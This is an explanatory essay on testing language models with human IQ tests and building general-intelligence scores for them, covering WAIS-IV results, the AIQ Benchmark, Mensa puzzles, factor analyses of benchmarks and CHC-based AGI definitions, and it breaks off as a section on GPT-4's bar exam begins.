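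Scores also varied between subtests of the same index. Subtests are scored from about 1 to 19, with an average of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to an average young adult on the balance puzzles (10) and on matrices, which are grids of shapes with one missing (8). It scored only 2 on choosing the pieces that make up a shape and 1 on spotting what is missing from a picture. Within the verbal index, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 19 on general knowledge but only 6 on vocabulary.

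### How conversion changes a task

The Digit Span subtest measures how well a person can hold digits in mind after an examiner reads them aloud. When the digits are given in a written prompt, a language model can copy them and does not need a human kind of short-term memory. Roivainen had thought it impossible to give a chatbot this subtest because it had nothing resembling short-term memory. In 2024 all ten models repeated nine digits, the longest sequence on the test, which only 17.5 percent of people aged 25 to 29 manage. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that access to the full text gave the models an advantage on some subtests.

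Results from Gemini Nano, a small model designed to run on devices such as phones, show how little the forward version demanded. The model repeated nine digits but could reverse only three, which about 98 percent of young adults can do. It also failed every item that asked it to put a mix of letters and numbers in order. Reversing and sorting require rearranging the characters, even when they are in view.

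One way to find out how much a conversion matters is to give the converted test to people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, did this with a test of spatial working memory. The test-taker opens boxes in search of hidden tokens and has to remember which boxes are worth opening. The score rewards finding tokens and penalises needless moves:

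score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

Someone who finds 6 of 8 tokens in 40 guesses, 10 of them avoidable errors, scores 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. Language models keep nothing between turns except the text they receive, so they were given a record of every earlier move. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could also see the record, which means it closed about four-fifths of the gap to a perfect score. A model's score on the converted test therefore measures how well it uses information, and is almost no evidence of how well it retains it.

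OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. With the picture alone, therefore, it was losing points mostly on reading the grid.

Describing pictures in words can change a model's score as much as leaving digits in view. Maxim Lott runs Tracking AI, a website that gives IQ puzzles to language models. In *AIs ranked by IQ*, a post of March 2024, he recalled that GPT-4 had been "unscoreable" on a picture test. After he described the pictures in words, it scored an IQ of 85. Whoever writes such a description decides which features of the picture matter, much as Sanghi and Dowe did when they retyped puzzles for their Perl program. Pictures were still a handicap a year later. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) ranked 24 models by their Tracking AI scores, and text-only models took all of the top ten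 places, ahead of every model that worked from pictures.

Test format still affects the scores of late-2026 models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. One could defend either figure as the fair comparison with people, who keep their train of thought throughout a test.

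### The AIQ Benchmark

Many of the 2024 scores were at the top or bottom of the Wechsler scale, where the test cannot register further change. Part of the same team therefore built a harder set of tests, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark, which they describe in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026). It has 428 questions in nine subtests, most of them modelled on the WAIS-IV.

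In four subtests, the model has to match, reverse or sort strings of digits, or of digits and letters. These strings have at most nine items on the WAIS-IV and up to 1,600 on the AIQ Benchmark. The model picks the right string from four options, and the wrong ones differ from it only slightly, for example by two swapped digits. This is much harder for a person than the original, but it tests memory even less and mainly requires careful comparison of long strings. A programmer could solve all four subtests in a few lines of code.

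The balance puzzles come in two versions, one with pictures of scales and one that describes the scales in words. A hard example in words has three balanced scales:

- 3 hearts balance 1 rectangle and 1 triangle.
- 2 rectangles balance 2 squares and 1 heart.
- 3 squares balance 1 heart and 1 triangle.

The question is what balances 5 rectangles. The three equations determine only the ratios of the four unknown weights. If a heart weighs 8, a rectangle weighs 11, a triangle 13 and a square 7. The correct option is 2 hearts and 3 triangles, which weigh 55 (16 + 39), the same as 5 rectangles.

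The remaining subtests are vocabulary, completing patterns, and finding what is missing from a picture. For the last one, the researchers generated images with an AI program and removed a part by hand. They gave all the subtests to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, and to several OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three of the Gemini models.

| Subtest | Questions | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
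|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 184 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Balance puzzles in words | 39 | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Four tasks with digits and letters | 18 each | 38.9 to 66.7 | 88.9 to 100 | 100 |
| Pattern completion | 45 | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Balance puzzles in pictures | 39 | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Missing part of a picture | 49 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

Pattern completion questions have five options, so guessing would earn about 20 percent. 1.5 Flash scored 28.9 percent, with a margin of error from 17.8 to 42.2 percent, so it may have been guessing. After adjusting for differences in question difficulty, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues estimate that 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly were about 52 times those of 1.5 Flash. If 1.5 Flash had a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, 3.1 Pro would have about a 98 percent chance.

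The researchers interpret these results more pessimistically. They write that "visual-perceptual organization remained largely stagnant" and suggest that models may have a basic architectural limit that more data and computing power will not remove. They base this mainly on the missing-part pictures. "Stagnant" fits the first three models, which got 26, 27 and 26 right answers out of 49, but not the next three, which got 31, 34 and 39. Between 1.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, the number of misses fell from 23 to 10. This was the slowest improvement among the three picture subtests, and the researchers also call it "slower" in their discussion.

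The gap between words and pictures has also closed on the balance puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 20 points higher when the puzzles were given in words, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 right in both versions. An architectural limit is still possible, since 3.1 Pro missed a fifth of the pattern items and a fifth of the missing-part items, but it would have to be much narrower than the 2024 scores suggested.

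Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concede that the benchmark is unlikely to be sensitive enough for future models. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 100 percent on three of the four digit and letter tasks. Vocabulary hardly distinguished any of the models, because they did about as well on rare words as on common ones. The researchers want to keep producing new questions and measure each generation against a reference model, as they did with 1.5 Flash. This would show progress from one model to the next, but not how a model compares with people, because the AIQ Benchmark has no human norms and therefore does not give an IQ, despite its name.

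### Other tests made for people

In 2025, Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues gave 18 models a self-scoring IQ test, first published in 1996, with 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual questions (*Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*). The smallest models, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had estimated IQs of 89 to 110, and the largest had 111 to 131, according to Petrova's *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (2026).

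The best models reached about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. Models also did better on text on the WAIS-IV, but the gap there was much larger. A visual IQ of 103 is average, while GPT-4o's perceptual index of 58 on the WAIS-IV would be a severe disability in a person. The two tests use different visual puzzles and norms, and the norms of the home test, which dates from 1996, are probably rougher than those of the WAIS. Despite the average visual score, every model scored zero on the home test's questions about counting shapes hidden inside a larger overlapping figure.

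The models also did poorly with numbers. GPT-4 answered 79 percent of verbal questions correctly but only 53 percent of numerical ones, and no model solved more than 20 percent of the missing-number puzzles. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe's program did well on similar number series using a short list of rules. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so this weakness doesn't apply to them.

Abdelkarim and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat in its creative, balanced and precise modes, which used the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored highest, at up to 132, and the balanced mode lowest, so a model's reported IQ depends partly on its instructions.

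Haznitrama and colleagues gave two further tests to ten models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The first was Raven's matrices, missing-shape puzzles that psychologists often use to measure reasoning without language. The team presented some puzzles as pictures and others as grids of letters and symbols. People had solved 81 percent of the picture puzzles in earlier research, but nine volunteers solved only 43 to 44 percent of the symbolic ones. The models did better with symbols than with pictures. GPT-5, for example, solved 54 percent of the symbolic puzzles when it had to choose an answer and 61 percent when it wrote its own. The symbolic puzzles were new ones built on similar principles, not translations of the pictures, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. Still, the choice of format could determine whether a tester concluded that people or models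 were ahead, with pictures favoring people.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people match cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule. Once they have found it, the examiner changes it without warning. Adapting this test for language models changes what it measures less than adapting Digit Span does, because a model that can see its earlier moves still has to infer the current rule from which answers were right. The models did best on this test of the three, and more of them reached the human range.

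### Public and private puzzles

Tracking AI's main test is a public one from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, so its questions may be in a model's training data. Lott also put together a second set of questions that he keeps offline. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that OpenAI's o1 model answered 25 of the 35 Mensa questions correctly, a better score than about 90% of people would get. On the offline questions, it still clearly outscored other models.

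The models kept their ranking on the private test but scored lower than on the public one, as image-recognition programs did on the new version of ImageNet. In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the private one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš and Gams, 2025) collected Tracking AI's scores from May 2024 to September 2025. The best public score rose from about 80 to 140, and the best private score from about 70 to 125.

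Jaš and Gams suspect contamination because older models compare fairly well with newer ones on the public test, while nearly all the best results on the private test belong to recent models. One would expect this pattern if the older models had seen the Mensa questions. The size of the gap between scores on the two tests is less informative, since the private test may be harder and outsiders cannot check its norms. Lott could give both tests to the same few hundred people to find out how much of the 15 to 20 point gap comes from difficulty and how much from leaked questions.

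Scores continued to rise in 2026. In April, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported the record score on the public test. In July, the GPT-5.6 models reached 136 on the private test, ahead of Claude 5 Fable at 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). No model had scored above 130 on that test before. Its questions are unpublished, so leaks are a poor explanation for the improvement, and the models had become better at this kind of puzzle. The version of GPT-5.6 that works from pictures also scored 136, which is further evidence that visual reasoning had not stalled.

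Both records fell below the straight lines Jaš and Gams had drawn through the earlier data. Those lines reached 160 on the public test by May 2026 and 140 on the private one by June. But a 35-question test is too short for precise comparisons at this level. If someone with 25 right answers outscores nine people in ten, only ten questions are left to distinguish among the top tenth.

### IQ figures without an IQ test

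Some published IQ figures for language models come from AI benchmarks rather than IQ tests. In May 2026 the investor Ryan Shea launched AI IQ, a website that places more than 50 models on the human IQ scale. According to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), Shea takes results from twelve benchmarks, converts each to an IQ with a curve he adjusted by hand, and averages them over four areas: abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 136. The benchmarks have no norms from a representative sample of people, so the scale depends on Shea's judgement about what each result is worth, and a 136 on it is not equivalent to a 136 on the WAIS. The figures may still rank models sensibly, and some business users said that they matched their experience.

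Another method converts the rarity of an achievement into an IQ score. *What AI scores while we can still keep score*, an essay of August 2026, estimates that one American in about 8 million achieves a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On a bell curve, that is about 5.16 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 100 + 15 × 5.16 ≈ 177. Two AI systems had perfect scores in July 2026, so the essay gives them a "Math IQ" of at least 177. The arithmetic is right, but the same method would give a pocket calculator a very high arithmetic IQ. Most of those 8 million people also never trained for the contest, so the figure measures opportunity and interest as well as ability.

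A model's IQ means little without the name of the test, as the results for GPT-4 and its variant GPT-4 Turbo show. Shea's method gives GPT-4 Turbo an IQ of about 75, and GPT-4 scored 85 on the puzzles Lott described to it. On the WAIS-IV, GPT-4 Turbo scored 136 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 50 for perceptual reasoning.

### What a profile of subtests is good for

Critics of AI IQ argued in VentureBeat that models' abilities are too uneven to sum up in a single number, and the WAIS-IV results support them. The results are also the best argument for giving such tests, because the separate scores revealed the unevenness, which Roivainen's five verbal subtests would have missed. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also narrowed down the models' weakness with pictures. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores rose from 1 to 8 on matrices and from 1 to 10 on balance puzzles,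 but stayed at 1 on missing parts. Two years later, missing parts was still the picture subtest on which the Gemini models had improved most slowly.

Abdelkarim and colleagues defend IQ tests as a standard benchmark, with a human reference, for tracking models over the years. Such comparisons work best when the models take the same subtest in the same format. If two models both have the digits in context, the one that can reverse eight digits is better at reversing digits than the one that can reverse three, whatever the subtest measures in people.

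The names of the subtests are a greater problem. A reader who sees "Working memory: 150" may expect the system to remember a conversation next week, but copying digits from a prompt is no evidence that it will. Low scores are just as easy to misread. A model that fails a matrix puzzle may have reasoned badly or misread the shapes, and each fault needs a different remedy. Haznitrama and colleagues distinguished these causes by examining the models' mistakes. On the box-search task, weaker models often named boxes that did not exist, which is a failure to read the picture or follow the instructions. Stronger models more often reopened boxes they had already found empty.

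The versions of the tests that were hard for people also tended to be hard for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their results had rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.79 with human results, about the same as between one person and another. For the other eight models, the correlations were near zero or negative. A negative correlation means that a model tended to do relatively well on the versions where people struggled.

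## Whether a machine's abilities can be added up into one score

A person's IQ is informative because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The same may not be true of machines, and GPT-4o's uneven results on the WAIS are a reason to doubt it. A single score for a machine therefore needs its own justification. Researchers have tried to provide one in two ways, by showing that abilities correlate across AI models as they do across people, and by deciding which abilities general intelligence requires and how much each should count.

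### When two groups can take the same test

Anyone who compares a machine's score with human norms assumes measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. In a simple model, a test-taker's expected score is

expected score = a + b × ability

Here ability is measured in standard deviations from the human average, a is the score of someone with average ability, and b is the number of points each additional standard deviation adds. If a and b are the same in both groups, equal scores indicate equal ability.

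Suppose that a person with an average memory can repeat seven digits, and that each standard deviation above average adds two more. Repeating nine digits then suggests a memory one standard deviation above average. A language model that copies the digits from its prompt would score nine however good or bad its memory was, so its score is no evidence about memory.

Psychologists check for invariance when they translate a test or use it in a new population. They give the test to many people in both groups, estimate a and b for each subtest, and see whether one set of values fits both groups. If only a differs, the scores may still rank people correctly within each group, but comparisons between the groups are unfair.

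A century of evidence about human IQ tests does not automatically apply to machines. IQ scores predict school results and job performance among people, but a machine's score would support the same predictions only if it came from the same abilities. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) accept that some human categories, such as reasoning and comprehension, are meaningful for machines, but they consider others, including working memory and processing speed, much less useful.

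### The search for g among AI models

A first step towards checking this is to find out how machines' scores on different tests are related. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used results on 12 tests from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models, many of them near copies of one another, and kept 591 that were reasonably distinct. The tests covered mathematics, specialist knowledge, reading and common sense.

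Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. The tests' average loading on the factor was 0.81. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for (0.81² ≈ 0.66).

Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which made their scores very reliable, and reliable scores correlate more strongly. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests. The tests were also more alike than those in an IQ battery, since none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. This similarity doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales are also alike and correlate at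 only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

The correlations also depend on the range of models tested. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, arithmetic, vocabulary and height would correlate strongly, because all three increase with age. Model size could have a similar effect here, since the models ranged from about 100 million parameters to more than 80 billion. Size accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

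Ilić and Gignac named the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skills a model acquired in training. The distinction matters to testers because achievement gives less reason to expect success on unfamiliar problems.

A general factor describes differences between models, so even a very strong one would not show that any of these models has general intelligence. A group of weak models could have one too. The factor also cannot reveal a weakness that all the models share. For example, the correlations would be the same whether or not every model forgot each conversation as soon as it ended.

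### Whether the general factor is weakening

David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, looked at how the factor has changed over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used principal component analysis, which has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that every benchmark contributes equally.
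3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, which Krakauer treats as the general factor.
4. Divide the variance of that sum by the number of columns, which is the total variance after step 2.

He had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. The first principal component had a variance of 4.50, so it accounted for 4.50 / 5 = 90 percent of the total variance. This is not directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 66 percent, because principal components also include some of the variation specific to single tests.

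When all the correlations are equal, the share follows from a simple formula. For K benchmarks that all correlate at r, it is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With four benchmarks and r = 0.9, the share is (1 + 2.7) / 4 = 92.5 percent. With no correlation, it is 25 percent, the minimum for four benchmarks.

Krakauer then left out the science benchmark, which gave him 22 models, and analysed four periods separately.

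| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the peak to all the companies using the same method, training larger models on more data, which raised every ability together. The companies then began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved more on hard mathematics and science than on recalling facts.

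The 90 percent figure partly reflects release dates. Newer models are better at nearly everything, just as older pupils are, and this alone produces correlations. To correct for this, Krakauer estimated each benchmark's straight-line trend over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. The general factor's share was still 77 percent, down from 90, and all the correlations remained positive.

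He could not correct for two other influences. The models learned from overlapping collections of internet text, so two benchmarks may correlate because the same pages help with both. Companies also tune their models to commonly reported benchmarks, which can raise several scores at once without any general improvement.

The evidence that the first component's share fell is weaker than the evidence that a general factor exists. Four models can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so the first component's share in the last period had to be at least a third, whatever the scores were. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor, and he found none in the earlier periods either, using permutation tests, which compare the real data with shuffled data. The drop from 92 to 80 percent is also based on few models, eight for the first figure and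 seven for the second.

A ceiling effect could also have contributed. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of the older benchmarks. The remaining differences are partly noise, which lowers the correlations even if a single ability lies behind all the scores. Krakauer recognises that such benchmarks are useless for factor analysis but still interprets the decline as real specialisation.

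Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, which he takes as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But removing the factor produces negative correlations by itself. With five equally weighted benchmarks, what remains for each model must add up to zero, so the average correlation has to be about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Contest mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

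### A score out of 100 for AGI

The other approach starts with a list of abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues took from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy. Carroll contributed a 1993 survey of many studies of how test scores correlate. The hierarchy has g at the top and about 16 broad abilities below it, such as reasoning with new problems, visual processing and short-term memory. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as mentally rotating a shape, are at the base. Most major IQ tests now follow this hierarchy to some extent.

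Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities, none of them physical, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. For each ability, they describe narrower tasks and how many points each task is worth.

| Ability | One of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
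| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
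| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5's total is

9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57

and GPT-4's is 27. The smaller entries show where GPT-5 lost points. In retrieval, for example, it earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts.

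The tasks are descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a model by hand with the best tests available at the time, so the definition should date more slowly than a published benchmark, but two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

In August 2026 the project's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models do much better on picture puzzles, so the score of 57 no longer describes the best systems.

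Some readers use the total to measure how far AI is from AGI. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025), Khoja and Hiscott took the total to mean that AI was halfway to AGI and that the rest would mostly need ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, later repeated his forecast of a 50 percent chance that a model will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

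These scores are a poor basis for extrapolating. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall, but no higher in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. These three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked. The blog essay *Continual Learning* argues that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive while progress on memory storage is effectively zero. Khoja may still be right, but his forecast needs evidence about how hard memory is to build, which the total score does not provide.

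### How far one ability can make up for another

Adding up points assumes that a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. He points out that human abilities depend on one another (reasoning, for example, depends on working memory) and that the weakest part often limits a complex system.

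He uses a family of averages with one adjustable number, p. For n scores from 0 to 100, the average is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit as p approaches 0 is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

The table compares the rules on two invented systems and GPT-5. The even system scores 50 on all ten abilities, and the uneven one scores 90 on five and 10 on the other five.

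| Rule | Even | Uneven | GPT-5 | What can make up for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 50 | 50 | 57 | The same number of points on any other ability |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 50 | 30 | 0 | The same proportional gain elsewhere, unless the low score is zero |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 50 | 18 | 0 | Only much larger gains elsewhere, and nothing if it is zero |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 50 | 10 | 0 | Nothing |

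GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because its score for long-term memory storage is zero, and multiplying by zero cancels the other nine scores:

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one rule. He calls this a coherence-based measure because a system with balanced abilities keeps its score as the rule becomes stricter. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7. He used an earlier set of scores in which GPT-5's total was 58, but this makes little difference.

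The stricter rules have a practical weakness because their results depend heavily on how a grader marks near-failures. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 1 percent would raise its geometric mean from 0 to about 39, but its arithmetic mean by only a tenth of a point. A memory storage score of 30 percent would give a geometric mean of 54. No one can grade memory precisely enough to justify such large changes. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, but that result depends on the number chosen.

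Fourati supports his measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and that these scores are closer to the model's 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability have no common unit, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have matched a different average.

The right rule depends on how the system will be used. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90 overall but 0 on memory storage, and say that it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. On Fourati's measure, a system with nine perfect scores and a 0 on memory storage would get less than 40. Even 40 may be too high for a personal assistant that has to remember a client's wishes for months, while 90 may be too low for a translator of single documents. For judging whether a system is AGI,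 the minimum is closest to the definition, because AGI requires breadth and a missing ability is a gap in it.

### Disputes over weights, human abilities and notes

Equal weights look neutral, but they depend on how one divides up the abilities. Some CHC theorists group general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics under one heading of acquired knowledge. If they counted as a single ability, GPT-5 would average 97 on it, and its overall score would fall from 57 to 47 with no change in what it can do:

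(97 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 8 ≈ 47

GPT-4's score would fall from 27 to 19. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are one choice among many, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability as well as the total. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights would rank it below GPT-4.

A deeper objection is that the test uses human abilities as its template. CHC theory groups abilities by how scores vary among people, and machines' scores may vary differently. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four CHC abilities below their general factor but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they are defining human-level AI, so people are the right standard however a machine's abilities are organised. This is a good defence of using the list as a checklist, but it doesn't justify the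 total, because the theory describes correlations among people and does not show that ten equally weighted abilities add up to a machine's general intelligence.

The template also leaves out how a machine acquired its abilities. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. A program that had enormous amounts of practice and one that learns from two examples could have the same CHC profile. Aguilera Briones concludes that Chollet's measure, the CHC profile and DeepMind's levels of AGI are three different quantities rather than three estimates of one, so averaging them would not settle how intelligent a machine is.

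People disagree most about whether external memory should count. Developers often make up for a model's poor long-term memory by putting whole documents into its context window, the text it can work with at one time, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computing power and do not scale to weeks of experience, and that searching a database does not replace learning from experience. They suggest that real long-term memory might require a part of the model that keeps adjusting as it learns.

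The opposite view is that a model should be tested with its tools, because people rely on notes and calendars too. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. In a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools and measure only how well it keeps track of information, regardless of the method it uses.

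Definitions alone can't settle this dispute, but the choice of task can help. A system that recalls yesterday's shopping list by looking it up in its notes has done what the user needed. Notes may not be enough to get better at a game over a month of play, and a tester can measure whether the system improves. Tools make some tests pointless. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history test, which no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet. They would at least give the human comparison group the same tools.

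### Profiles without a total

Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 framework has ten faculties and does not combine them into one score. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. They would also measure speed alongside all ten, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware.

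Testers would first give the system many private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. This partly solves the problem of norms, since the people and the machine take the same test. It does not establish measurement invariance, because the people and the machine may still succeed or fail for different reasons. Burnell and colleagues list this kind of uncertainty among those that testers should report.

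In this framework, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample on each. If people's scores on the ten faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all of them. Using this standard as the threshold for AGI would require a system to have a more even profile than most people have.

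The main obstacle is that many of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many good tests of other faculties are public, so the questions may be in models' training data. The profiles in their paper describe invented systems. When they published the framework, they also launched a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, to build the missing tests.

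### Rating what each task demands

Zhou and colleagues base their "general scales" on the questions instead of the test-takers. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand a question can make, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven concern mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five concern fields of knowledge, and two concern other things that make a question hard. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

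After checking that a language model's ratings agreed with people's, the researchers used it to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks. They then gave the questions to 15 models. For each demand, they plotted how a model's success rate fell as the level rose and derived an ability score from the curve. A model that usually succeeds at level 3 but usually fails at level 4 has an ability score between 3 and 4.

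Rating questions by what they demand avoids a problem with the search for g, where the factor changes with the models and benchmarks in the sample. A general factor from 2023 may not be the same as one from 2025. A question's rating stays the same when new models appear, and a model's profile does not depend on which other models took the test. The scales also have no upper limit, so testers can add harder questions when models can answer the hardest current ones.

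A tester can use the profile to predict performance by comparing it directly with a task's demands. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability (2.25) is well above the average demand (1.25), but it will probably fail because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2. Its strength on the third scale does not make up for this. Zhou and colleagues found that a predictor based on the demand ratings forecast success on individual questions better than predictors based on the text alone, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

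They also used the ratings to examine the benchmarks. Many required abilities they were not supposed to test, or lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to test. Others were hard only because of their length. If a model gets a simple addition right 95 percent of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), although ten additions require no more mathematical ability than one. The rubrics rate this kind of difficulty separately, under volume.

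The profiles also helped explain differences between models. Larger models scored higher mainly on the knowledge scales. Models that reason at length before answering scored higher on logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, on understanding other people. A single total would have shown both improvements but not which abilities they came from.

The scales still depend on judgement, since people decided what the 18 demands are and what counts as level 3 or 4. Their success at prediction is evidence that the levels mean something for machines, and correlations between people's test scores could not have provided that evidence. But Zhou and colleagues chose demands that apply to language models and dropped others, such as hearing. A model also answers the questions in a single sitting, so the scales cannot yet measure whether a system will remember next month what it learned today.

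## The bar exam and what a percentile means

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new language model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. Psychologists design IQ tests to rank people, but bar examiners only want to keep out candidates who know too little law to practise. Somebody had to choose which people to compare GPT-4 with, and its percentile depends heavily on that choice.

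### The exam GPT-4 took

Most American states require new lawyers to pass a bar exam. Many use the Uniform Bar Exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners writes. It takes 12 hours over two days. The version GPT-4 took had three parts, worth 400 points in total.

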